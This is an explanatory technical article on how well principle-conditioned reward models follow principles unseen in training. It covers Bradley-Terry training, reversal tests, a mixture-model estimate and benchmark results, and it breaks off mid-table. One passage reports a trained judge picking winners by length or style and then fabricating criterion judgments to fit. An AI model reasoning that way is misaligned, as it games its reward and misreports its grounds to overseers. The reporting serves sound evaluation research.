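# How well principle-conditioned reward models generalize to new principles

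## What is a principle-conditioned reward model, and when is a principle new to it?

A reward model scores or ranks candidate answers to a prompt. Developers of AI assistants use its scores to train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several finished answers. Most reward models take two inputs, the prompt and the answer. A principle-conditioned reward model also takes a written principle, such as "prefer short answers", that states what makes an answer better. Researchers also call this third input a criterion, a rubric item or a context, and they call a list of principles a rubric. Changing the principle may reverse the ranking of the same two answers. The problem of generalization is whether the model still ranks answers correctly under a principle that was not in its training data.

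### How preference pairs train a reward model

The usual training material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks the better one. People supply the labels, or other language models do. An ordinary reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number, r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard way to fit that number, which rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that answer A beats answer B depends on their two scores:

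P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that A wins is 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the labelled winner. If the label marks A as the winner, the loss is 0.20 and the correction is small. If it marks B, the loss is 1.70 and a much larger correction raises B's score and lowers A's. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

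The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying strength, which is a big assumption when people want different things. If 100 people compare a short answer with a long one and 70 choose the short one, the best-fitting difference in strength is ln(70/30), about 0.85. The model then ranks the short answer first for everybody, including the 30 who preferred the long one. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement between human annotators of only about 65% on such two-way choices. It attributes much of the disagreement to circumstances that the prompt leaves out. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

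Direct evidence for this comes from *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025), which used 10,794 comparisons on creative and everyday questions from LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Two annotators re-read 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases. GPT-4o then wrote plausible criteria for preferring each answer in every pair. Clustering these criteria did not separate those that favoured the actual winners from those that favoured the losers (an adjusted Rand index of 0.001, where 0 is chance level). This evidence is suggestive rather than firm, because the criteria are GPT-4o's hypotheses about users' reasons and nobody asked the users. It also concerns only subjective questions, whereas in arithmetic nearly everyone prefers the correct answer.

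### Scoring one answer, two answers or a list

A pointwise scorer reads one answer at a time and gives it a number. The Bradley-Terry model above is pointwise, even though it learns from pairs. A pairwise scorer reads both answers together and outputs the winner or the probability that one of them wins. A listwise scorer reads all the candidates at once and outputs a ranking, often with a score for each.

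Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that ranking ten answers by pairwise comparison can take 45 model calls, compared with ten for pointwise scoring and one for listwise. Pairwise scorers also have trouble with a single answer, since they have nothing to compare it with. However, Jia and colleagues argue that scoring each answer alone can miss subtle differences that show only side by side, and they trained both a pointwise and a pairwise version of their model.

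The Plackett-Luce model is the usual extension of Bradley-Terry for training on whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, choosing the best answer from the full list, then the best of the remainder, and so on. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

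Whether a reward model compares two answers or scores one at a time affects what a principle can mean. "Prefer the shorter answer" is clear for a pair, but a pointwise scorer receives only one answer, so it has to turn the instruction into an absolute scale of brevity.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score or compare answers, without special training. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) sets up judges in all three formats. Judges are relevant here because a developer can put any principle into the prompt, although the principle may not affect the score much.

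### The principle as an input

Yu and colleagues named the task "principle-following" and defined it as a function S(P, Q, X) that scores how well a candidate answer X to prompt Q satisfies principle P. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) had already built an "instructable" reward model along these lines in *SALMON*. The Bradley-Terry training is almost unchanged. Jia and colleagues use the same loss but add the criterion to the input of each score, and the label now marks the better answer under that criterion. Each comparison in their data appears twice, with a different criterion and the opposite winner each time.

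Take the prompt "Why does bread rise?" Answer A is one sentence: yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide, and the dough traps the gas. Answer B takes four paragraphs to go through fermentation, gluten, temperature and what happens in the oven. A working principle-conditioned model might score them like this (the numbers are invented):

| Principle | Score of A (short) | Score of B (long) | Probability that A wins |
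|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefer short answers." | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| "Prefer answers that explain every step." | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.18 |

A model that computes only S(Q, X) gives A and B one score each, so it ranks them in the same order on both rows and must get one row wrong, however good its training data.

A scorer's general preference is the ranking it gives when its input contains no principle. This preference comes from pretraining and ordinary preference data. Adding a principle does not erase it, because the same model weights compute the scores with and without the principle. In an idealised formalism from Pitis and colleagues, the score of an answer without context is the average of its scores under every possible context, weighted by how likely each context is given the prompt. Stating the principle should put all of the weight on one context. If the principle has too little effect on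 a model, its scores stay near the average. Pitis and colleagues note that ordinary Bradley-Terry training does not produce exactly this average, so the formalism is a guide rather than a description of any trained model.

Principle-conditioned reward models are appealing in practice because a new principle should need no new training data. To change what an ordinary reward model favours, developers write a new guide for annotators, collect fresh comparisons and train again. Sun and colleagues count 1,418,091 human preference annotations behind LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's 2023 assistant. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should go into detail. One principle-conditioned model could serve both, with a different sentence for each. *AdaPRA* (2026) applies the design to data-science agents, giving rubrics as input to a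 scorer that judges long sequences of actions. But developers can skip the new training data only if the scores are right for principles the model was not trained on. If the scores are wrong, they look normal but reflect the general preference, and the assistant in training drifts towards answers the developer did not ask for.

At least one result suggests that conditioning can work. Jia and colleagues ranked a set of language models by how often their answers beat a fixed baseline, once under a preference for long answers and once under a preference for short ones. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.83, where −1 means an exact reversal. However, the researchers cite the same conflict between detailed and concise answers from their own preference data, so the result concerns a familiar principle.

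### Models that write their own principles

Several recent reward models also produce principles, so they are easy to confuse with the models described so far. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, which reads a prompt and its candidate answers, generates its own principles, writes a critique and scores each answer from 1 to 10. When there are several answers, its training reward is +1 if it scores the labelled best answer highest and −1 otherwise. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) splits the work between a rubric generator and a judge and trains both towards the same kind of fixed label.

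In these systems, the label exists before any principle does, and the principle is used to recover it. For example, in a preliminary experiment by Liu and colleagues on a hard set of chat comparisons, Google's Gemma-2-27B reached 59.1% accuracy with no principles, 64.0% with principles it had generated, and 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o had generated and the researchers had filtered to keep those that led to the labelled winner. A good principle here was one that agreed with an existing preference label. This kind of training does not reward a model for changing its verdict when a user supplies a different principle.

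A model's verdict can also fail to follow from the rubric it generates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that a model rewarded only for the final winner can choose that winner by length or style, then fill in judgments on each criterion to match. After such training, their model's accuracy on the final preference rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, while its accuracy on individual criteria, measured against references drawn from human feedback, fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. Their remedy includes a separate small model, used only during training, that judges one criterion at a time without seeing the rest of the rubric or the final verdict. Together with guidance from reference rubrics, it raised accuracy on individual criteria to 65.75%. This small model is itself a principle-conditioned scorer, since it takes the criterion as an input.

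Pitis and colleagues provide the mathematics that separates the two problems. Let c be the principle that the user really has in mind and ĉ the one that the model infers. Write Δ for the true difference in score between two answers and Δ̂ for the model's estimate, with a subscript for the principle in force. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

In the bread example, suppose the user wants brevity and the true difference in favour of A is 1.5. Given "prefer short answers", the model computes 1.0. When it has to infer the principle, it infers "explain every step" and computes −0.5. Of the total error of 2.0, 0.5 comes from poor scoring under the right principle and 1.5 from inferring the wrong one. Stating the principle removes the 1.5 but not the 0.5, which may be larger for a principle the model was not trained on.

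### Ways in which a principle can be new

An unseen principle is one that did not occur in the scorer's own training data. The underlying language model has almost certainly read about brevity, tact and jargon in pretraining, so even an unseen principle is not wholly unfamiliar to it. The table lists six kinds of novelty, roughly from easiest to hardest, for a scorer whose training data contain "prefer short answers" and other principles about style, tone and structure. The order is a judgement about how far each kind requires the scorer to go beyond its training data, and some cases will not fit it.

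| Kind of novelty | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "Reward brevity." |
| Held-out principle of a familiar kind | "Prefer answers free of jargon." |
| New kind of principle | "Prefer answers that state how certain each claim is." |
| New combination or priority order | "Correctness comes first; between two correct answers, the shorter wins." |
| Personal preference | "The reader is a retired baker who already knows the chemistry." |
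| Reversal | "Prefer the answer that most readers would find less useful." |

To handle a reworded principle, a model needs to do little more than recognize a paraphrase, which language models already do well. Yu and colleagues test held-out principles of a familiar kind. They wrote 200 principles by hand in five categories (logic, content, structure, style and tone), used 150 for training and set aside 50 for their benchmark. Because all 200 come from one pool, many of the 50 are probably similar to some of the 150, and a good result may only show that the model can interpolate between known principles.

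Jia and colleagues come closer to testing a new kind of principle. They grouped their criteria into clusters and held out three broad categories for testing, 793 samples in all. The test criteria are still not far from the training criteria, because GPT-4o wrote both and they are likely to share its phrasing.

Combinations are harder for a different reason. A model could handle "be accurate" and "be long" separately and still get the priority between them wrong. When a short correct answer is compared with a long incorrect one, the right choice depends on whether accuracy or length ranks higher. Yu and colleagues include prioritised combinations in their definition of a principle, and they wrote a series of five that runs from "length only" to "accuracy only". For a case study on safety, they also wrote a principle outside their 200 that combined several competing goals: refuse harmful requests,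 avoid refusing safe ones, and offer gentle alternatives where a refusal is necessary.

When a principle is a personal preference, it often doesn't name the criterion. The scorer has to work out what the retired baker's profile implies for the bread question, and the same profile implies something else for a question about taxes. Pitis and colleagues found that models predicted preferences best from a specific criterion, less well from a description of a scenario, and least well from a user profile that had to serve for every prompt. This supports placing personal preferences late in the order, though the finding concerns only how specific a principle is, which is one part of novelty.

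A principle is a reversal because it conflicts with the general preference, more than because its content is unfamiliar. A reversed principle can be short and plain, and its opposite may be in the training data. Yu and colleagues' "length only" principle, which tells the scorer to ignore accuracy, becomes a reversal when the longer answer is wrong. The general preference helps somewhat under most other principles, since clear and accurate answers satisfy many of the principles people write, but under a reversal it favors the answer the principle ranks lower. Pitis and colleagues built their dataset of over 20,000 examples around this case, pairing each context with another that makes the other answer better.

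A new prompt is different from a new principle. If a model learned "prefer short answers" from questions about cooking, a question about astronomy is a new prompt under an old principle. If it then scores answers about cooking by their freedom from jargon, the prompt is familiar and the principle is new. Ordinary reward models also have to handle new prompts, so doing well on them doesn't show that a model can apply new principles. Jia and colleagues test the two separately, with 980 samples from eight reserved topics and the 793 from reserved categories of criteria. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, both the prompts and the principles differ from those in training. A high score on it therefore reflects both kinds of generalization, but a low score doesn't show which one failed.

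## How can one tell whether a model follows the principle or its own general preference?

A principle-conditioned reward model can do well at scoring the preferred answer higher in pairs labelled under a principle, even if the principle has no effect on its scores. People mostly write principles that ask for things readers already like, such as clarity and accuracy, so the answer that wins under the principle would often have won without it.

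### Why ordinary accuracy is not enough

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 900 of them the principle favours the answer that the scorer generally prefers anyway. A scorer that ignores principles gets 90%. This is its principle-blind accuracy, the accuracy it reaches with no principle in its input. A scorer that applies the principle correctly on a random half of the pairs and ignores it on the rest gets all 500 of the first half right and about 450 of the second, or about 95% overall. That is only about five points higher, even though this scorer uses the principle half the time.

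It helps to know how many pairs in a test depend on the principle. *DyCoRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for AI-generated images, gives priority in its benchmark to image pairs whose ranking can change with the criterion, and recommends reporting the proportion of such pairs. This proportion limits how well a scorer that ignores the principle can do. If 20% of the pairs in a test appear under two principles with opposite winners, and the other 80% have the same winner under every principle, such a scorer can reach 90% accuracy by getting all of the 80% and half of the 20% right.

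Ordinary preference benchmarks, which contain no principles, have a similar problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple predictors using only surface features of the two answers in each pair, such as length and punctuation. These predictors matched 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench, a common test of reward models, and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. A test of principle-following that reuses such pairs with their original winners would also give models credit for relying on surface features.

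### The reversal test

In a reversal test, the model judges the same preference pair under two principles that favor opposite responses, like the two in the bread example. A model that ignores the principle picks the same response both times, so it is right once per pair and scores 50%, however good its general preference is.

This also holds for a scorer whose choices are partly random. If it picks the short answer with probability p regardless of the principle, it is right with probability p in one case and 1 − p in the other, which averages to one half. A pairwise scorer with a habit unrelated to quality, such as always picking the answer shown first, also gets 50%.

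Jia and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 793 pairs without giving it any criteria. It agreed with the user's choice 65.1% of the time, so it scored 34.9% on the same pairs with the labels reversed. After they fine-tuned the model on preference data without criteria, it scored 62.3% and 37.7%. Both versions average 50.0% across the original and reversed labels.

A simpler check is to remove the principle and see whether accuracy falls, but this can mislead as well. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied personalized reward models that receive a user's past choices as example pairs instead of a written principle. On one dataset, adding the examples raised training accuracy from 48.44% to 97.06% for a Qwen model and from 49.55% to 99.81% for a Llama model, so the examples affected the scores. The researchers then swapped the "chosen"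 and "rejected" labels inside the example pairs, so that the history described a user with opposite tastes. On average, only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed. The models had used the examples but largely ignored which responses the user preferred. The researchers suspect that they relied on other cues, such as which questions the user had asked before.

The 14% figure needs careful interpretation because a reversed history doesn't always imply the opposite winner on a new question, so even a perfect model might change fewer than 100% of its predictions. A written principle is also more explicit than a set of examples about which responses to prefer, and may be easier for models to follow. Still, the experiment shows that a model can improve a lot when given context while responding only weakly to the preference that context indicates.

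### A reversal test built from real comparisons

Jia and colleagues ran a reversal test on LLM judges and on reward models they trained for the purpose, using the 10,794 LMArena comparisons described earlier. Users had preferred the first answer in 38.39% of these and the second in 40.39%, and the rest were ties. GPT-4o wrote 95,511 distinct criteria for preferring one answer or the other, and was told to keep them general and leave out details of the particular answers. About 52% of the criteria concern content, 26% style and 13% structure. Only 0.7% concern logic, probably because the researchers had chosen subjective questions.

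Each comparison gives two test items. The original item lists criteria that favor the answer the user chose, so that answer should win. The reversed item lists criteria that favor the other answer, which should then win. Items in the held-out criteria set have 4.7 criteria on average, so a scorer usually has several hints that point to the same answer.

The researchers trained on about 90% of the data and tested on the 980 comparisons with held-out topics and the 793 with held-out criteria. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to make Customizable Reward Models (CRMs). A CRM takes both answers at once and outputs the probability that a given one wins. A version that scored each answer separately did much worse. The judges, which received the same criteria in their prompts, were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 models of various sizes without the fine-tuning.

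Real users won't always supply criteria that fit the two answers so neatly. The researchers therefore made three harder versions of the reversed items:

- Removed: they dropped criteria at random, which cut the average from 4.7 to 2.0.
- Added: they mixed in criteria unrelated to the difference between the answers, which raised the average to 6.7.
- Replaced: they swapped some criteria for ones that favour the other answer, and kept the average at 4.7.

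The labelled winner stays the same in all three versions. The criteria left after removal still favour it, the added ones are irrelevant to the choice, and the replacements make up less than half of the list. The table gives accuracy in percent on the held-out criteria.

| Scorer | Original | Reversed | Removed | Added | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 94.7 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 71.5 |
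| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 93.1 | 82.5 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-32B (judge) | 91.1 | 81.5 | 75.9 | 75.0 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (judge) | 86.6 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (judge) | 57.3 | 49.3 | 44.1 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| CRM-4B (trained) | 97.6 | 97.0 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 90.5 |
| CRM-0.6B (trained) | 56.6 | 53.5 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 50.5 |

Every judge does worse on the reversed items than on the original ones. The gap is 6.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 13.1 for Qwen3-4B. Jia and colleagues attribute this gap to the judges' own training, which they think gave the models the crowd's average preferences. For CRM-4B the gap is only 0.6 points. But training did little for the smallest model, CRM-0.6B, which remains close to 50% on both kinds of item.

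Scores on held-out topics are similar and mostly a little higher. GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on the original items and 89.3% on the reversed ones, and CRM-4B scored 97.0% and 97.5%. This suggests that new criteria were slightly harder for the judges than new topics, and that neither was very difficult for CRM-4B.

Jia and colleagues also report an average over all five sets, and on held-out criteria CRM-4B beats GPT-4.1 by 94.6% to 83.3%. Because four of the five sets consist of reversed items, a scorer that ignored the principle and followed Qwen3-4B's general preference would average about 41% on this measure, not 50%. In the replaced set, the list contains criteria favoring each answer, and the correct winner is the one with more criteria on its side. This treats all criteria as equally important, so a scorer that gives more weight to one important criterion would lose points, even though a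 user might well agree with it.

### Estimating how often a scorer follows the principle

We can estimate how often the scorer follows the principle from its accuracies on original and reversed items. The simple mixture model below is our own, not Jia and colleagues'.

Assume that a scorer follows the principle on a fraction q of the pairs and chooses the right winner there. On the remaining fraction, 1 − q, it ignores the principle and uses its general preference. Let a be the probability that this general preference agrees with the original human choice. Then:

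Accuracy on original items = q + (1 − q)a

Accuracy on reversed items = q + (1 − q)(1 − a)

On the reversed items, a general preference that agrees with the human choice gives the wrong answer, which is why a becomes 1 − a. Adding the two lines makes a disappear:

Sum of the accuracies = 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

So q is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. A principle-blind scorer averages 50%, so its accuracies sum to 1 and its q is 0. The error rate is (1 − q)(1 − a) on the original items and (1 − q)a on the reversed ones, so a is the share of all errors that fall on the reversed items.

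Qwen3-4B scored 86.6% and 73.5% on the held-out criteria, so q = 0.866 + 0.735 − 1 = 0.601, which means the judge follows the criteria on about 60% of the pairs. Its error rates are 13.4% and 26.5%, which sum to 39.9%, so a = 26.5 / 39.9 = 0.66.

To check the estimate of a, Jia and colleagues' run of Qwen3-4B without any criteria can be used. It agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time, close to the 66% estimated from the runs with criteria. On the held-out topics, the accuracies of 86.2% and 78.6% give q = 0.65 and a = 0.61, and the measured agreement without criteria is 59.5%. If the judge had guessed when it failed to follow the criteria, a would be close to 0.50 in both cases, so the results fit better with it falling back on its general preference.

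The same calculation for GPT-4.1 and CRM-4B gives:

| Scorer | q, held-out criteria | a, held-out criteria | q, held-out topics | a, held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (judge) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| CRM-4B (trained) | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

GPT-4.1 was 94.7% accurate on the original items, but its q of 0.83 means that it ignored the criteria on about one pair in six. Accuracy on the original items also understates the differences between judges. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by 1.6 points in accuracy, but their q values are 0.83 and 0.76.

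CRM-4B made too few errors for its values of a to show whether the trained model still has a general preference. On the held-out criteria, it made about 19 errors on the original items and 24 on the reversed ones, so a is 24 out of 43, and a few different verdicts would change a substantially. The estimates of q are steadier. With 793 pairs, the sampling error on Qwen3-4B's q is about two percentage points.

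The harder sets have no matching original items, so calculating q for them requires a further assumption. If Qwen3-4B's a stayed at 0.66, its 57.8% on the replaced set would put q at about 0.36, compared with 0.60 on the full list. This figure is rough because even scorers that consider every criterion can make errors on a list with criteria on both sides.

The mixture model is a simplification, but q has a meaning that doesn't depend on it. The sum of the two accuracies minus 1 always equals the share of pairs the scorer judges correctly under both principles minus the share it judges wrongly under both. A scorer that always judged against the principle would have a q of −1. Qwen3-4B judged at least 60.1% of the pairs correctly under both principles, and at most 73.5%, the lower of its two accuracies. Counting these pairs directly would give the exact share.

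Psychologists have used the same algebra for decades to separate deliberate responses from automatic ones. Larry Jacoby developed the method, called the process dissociation procedure, to study memory. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* (Lundberg, Neel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a task in which people briefly saw a face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. A racial stereotype suggested the correct answer on some trials and the wrong one on others. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, a study of how people take another person's visual perspective, gives the probability of a correct response on consistent trials as C + A(1 − C) and the probability of an error on inconsistent trials as A(1 − C), where C is the controlled process and A the automatic one. These are the equations above,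 with q for C and a for A.

Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, reviews the procedure's history and notes that it needs strong assumptions, such as the independence of the two processes, which have caused controversy. For a reward model, independence would mean that its general preferences on the pairs where it ignores the principle are typical of its general preferences overall. This may be false, because a scorer is probably more likely to ignore a principle when its general preference strongly favors one answer. This would distort a but not q, because every pair on which the scorer ignores the principle adds exactly one right verdict and one wrong one. Qwen3-4B's inferred a is slightly higher than its measured agreement in both checks, as one would expect if it ignored the criteria mostly where its general preference was strong, but the difference is well within sampling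 error.

### Were the criteria too easy to match?

The biggest weakness of the study by Jia and colleagues is that GPT-4o read both answers before it wrote the criteria. If one answer has numbered steps and the other doesn't, GPT-4o is likely to propose "a step-by-step structure" as a reason to prefer the first. The scorer then only has to notice which answer has the steps. A person who writes a principle in advance hasn't seen the answers, so the principle may barely distinguish them or may favor each in some respects.

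The labels also come from GPT-4o. The labelled winner of a reversed item is the answer GPT-4o wrote criteria to favour, so the label is correct only if the criteria do favour that answer. Since GPT-4o also wrote the training criteria, part of CRM-4B's 11-point lead over GPT-4.1 may come from familiarity with GPT-4o's phrasing, which would be of little use with a real user.

The harder sets only partly address the problem. Removing more than half of the criteria lowered GPT-4.1's score by 6.6 points and CRM-4B's by 3.7, so the long lists did make the task easier. But GPT-4o still derived both the remaining criteria and the replacements from the two answers.

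*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) collected criteria differently. Its benchmark has 3,725 preference pairs covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote the criteria by hand from the prompt, and three annotators labelled each pair under them. The researchers discarded 23% of the instances because the criteria were invalid, and then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. This gives some idea of how often a criterion fails to settle a comparison when nobody has fitted it to the answers. The best commercial judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 66.54% when ties were allowed. This is far below the figures in the table for held-out criteria, but the two tests aren't directly comparable, since ties and the other media make the benchmark harder for reasons unrelated to principles.

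Their data also allow a test that needs only one criterion per pair. One can run the judge without a criterion, then group the pairs by whether the criterion agrees with that verdict. In the mixture model, a judge that falls back on its general preference is always right when the criterion agrees with that preference and always wrong when they conflict, so the difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates how often the judge falls back.

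### Stability is a separate property

Developers often test the stability of judges and reward models by checking whether the verdict stays the same when they reorder the answers, change the formatting or reword the instructions. A stable scorer may still fail to respond to changes that matter, as a judge that returns the same verdict for every input would.

Chen and colleagues measured both properties in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They kept the criterion fixed (whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence) and edited the claim. Some edits changed only the surface, such as formatting or clause order. Others changed the meaning, for example by removing "may" or extending a finding to a wider population. Three human annotators labelled the edits, and the study counted only those where a majority confirmed the intended effect. At settings chosen so that every judge was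 at least 90% stable, the seven judges on average kept their verdict on 94.5% of the surface edits and changed it on 31.9% of the edits that changed the meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive, at 56.1%. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 97.9% of the surface edits but changed it on only 9.3% of the others. The 31.9% is a lower bound on responsiveness, since a judge may respond to an edit too weakly to change its verdict.

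The study never changed the criterion, so it doesn't show how judges respond to a change of principle. Its distinction between changes that should alter the winner and changes that shouldn't still applies, however. Rewording "prefer short answers" as "reward brevity" tests stability, and a scorer that ignores the principle passes perfectly. Detecting such a scorer requires a change to the principle that should alter the winner.

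A model that follows the principle should also be stable when irrelevant wording changes. Wang and colleagues' flip rate counts how many predictions change when the preference changes, so a scorer that reacted erratically to any new wording would have a high flip rate too. The reversal test is less vulnerable to this because it counts only correct winners under each principle, and random changes of verdict average 50%. But it doesn't measure stability directly. When Jia and colleagues added irrelevant criteria, GPT-4.1 fell from 88.2% to 80.7% on the reversed items, while CRM-4B fell only from 97.0% to 94.6%.

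## How well do these models score principles held out of training?

Few published results on held-out principles come from reversal tests. Researchers usually write new principles, collect answers, label which answers best satisfy each principle, and measure how closely a model agrees with the labels. Models trained for this task do well on these tests, and one with 8 billion parameters roughly matches GPT-4.1. But models that receive no principle also score far above chance on the same tests, so the principle contributes much less than the headline scores suggest.

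### Prometheus and its unseen criteria

*PROMETHEUS* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early open model that grades answers by a criterion the user supplies. The researchers made Prometheus by fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat at two sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model reads an instruction, an answer, a criterion and a reference answer that deserves full marks, then writes feedback and gives a score from 1 to 5. Each criterion comes with a description of what earns each score. The researchers call the criterion and its descriptions a rubric, although it contains only one principle.

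To make the training data, the researchers wrote 50 criteria and had GPT-4 generate more, showing it four of the 50 at a time. They also had it paraphrase the new ones, and ended up with 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each criterion and, for each instruction, five answers meant to deserve scores of 1 to 5. Each answer's label is that intended score.

The paper uses two test sets, each with 1,000 new instructions. One reuses the training criteria and the other has 50 unseen criteria. The paper is inconsistent about where these 50 came from. One table lists them as hand-crafted, but the text describes the same process as for the training criteria, which would mean GPT-4 wrote most of both sets of criteria.

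Kim and colleagues checked for overlap between training and test criteria using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They repeatedly compared a random training criterion with a random test criterion and found low overlap. This is a weak check because even if every test criterion had exactly one near-copy among the 1,000 training criteria, a random draw would hit it only about once in 1,000 tries. Comparing each test criterion with its closest match would have been more informative. ROUGE-L also misses paraphrases, which GPT-4 had produced on request. For example, "Is the reply concise?" and "Does the answer avoid unnecessary length?" share almost no words.

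The table gives the Pearson correlation between each scorer's grades and the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Scorer | Prometheus's training criteria | Unseen criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B (judge) | 0.441 | 0.450 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B (judge) | 0.572 | 0.558 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (judge) | 0.636 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version (judge) | 0.742 | 0.743 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.860 | 0.847 |
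| Prometheus 13B | 0.861 | 0.860 |

Prometheus 13B does as well on unseen criteria as on the ones it trained on. However, it also beats GPT-4 at predicting the scores GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answers, which suggests that Prometheus learned some patterns in how the data was generated. Kim and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the test instructions and answers probably resemble the training ones even when the criterion is new.

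Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus on three sets of prompts from other projects, with answers from real assistants. The 13B model's correlation with GPT-4's grades was between 0.466 and 0.473 on all three, while GPT-4's correlation with its own repeated grades was between 0.835 and 0.952. Changing only the criterion barely lowered the 13B model's correlation, but changing the prompts and answers as well nearly halved it. Kim and colleagues suspect the drop comes from the style of the instructions, which are long and detailed in their own data and short in the other sets.

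A small comparison with people gave better results. Nine crowdworkers graded answers to 45 instructions, each with its own criterion. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with theirs, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4's. The instructions left out mathematics and coding, and some came from Prometheus's own test set.

Kim and colleagues also trained a 7B version that never receives the criterion. Its correlation fell from 0.860 to 0.837 on the training criteria and from 0.847 to 0.745 on the unseen ones, so the criterion matters more when it is new. The correlation of 0.745 is still high, probably because much of the criterion can be inferred from the other inputs. GPT-4 wrote each instruction to suit a criterion and wrote the reference answer to satisfy it. Removing the reference answer instead of the criterion lowered the correlation on unseen criteria even more, to 0.626. Reward models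 normally have no reference answer, so Prometheus's headline figures are probably too optimistic for that use.

*PROMETHEUS-VISION* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to answers about images, with 15,000 criteria that GPT-4V expanded from 50 hand-written ones. Its held-out test set, Perception-Bench, comes from the same process as the training data, so a high score on it is ambiguous in the same way.

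### How RABench works

Yu and colleagues built RABench in 2025 to test how well reward models adapt to new principles. Sun and colleagues had not released their SALMON reward model or its training data, so other researchers could not test it on their own principles. RABench uses the 50 principles that Yu and colleagues held back from their hand-written list of 200. Its prompts come from RewardBench and cover chat, mathematics, code and safety. Yu and colleagues discarded RewardBench's answers and labels, which reflect general helpfulness and harmlessness.

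Ten language models then answered each prompt, with an instruction to follow the principle. They ranged from small models with about a billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and other large ones. All ten had the same instruction, so their answers differ partly because some models are more capable than others.

Four LLM judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored every answer from 1 to 5 for adherence to the principle and ranked the answers. An algorithm merged the four rankings. It searched each judge's ranking for series of answers whose order at least three of the four judges supported, kept the longest one, and put the remaining answers at the end.

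As printed in the paper, this last step can rank an answer last even when every judge placed it in the top three. Suppose two judges rank five answers A, B, C, D, E and the other two rank them C, A, B, D, E. All four agree on the order A, B, D, E, but they split on whether C is better than A and B, so the algorithm keeps A, B, D, E and adds C at the end.

Human annotators probably caught many such cases. Two of them checked whether each ranking reflected adherence to the principle, and the researchers kept only the rankings that both approved. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 preference pairs, or about 32 pairs from eight to nine answers per ranking.

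The two annotators agreed on 89% of the rankings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which these figures imply would be about 74%. If both annotators approved rankings at the same rate, that rate was about 85%, and at least one of them rejected roughly one in five of the judges' rankings. The check is useful, but approving a ranking is easier than producing one, and annotators may accept an order they would not have chosen themselves.

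### Scores on RABench

Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything-8B from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on rankings under the other 150 principles. They compared it with LLM judges and with three older reward models that output a single number per answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. The last row is a version of RewardAnything-8B they trained and tested with no principles in its input.

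| Scorer | Chat | Code | Safety | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 60.3 | 67.6 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
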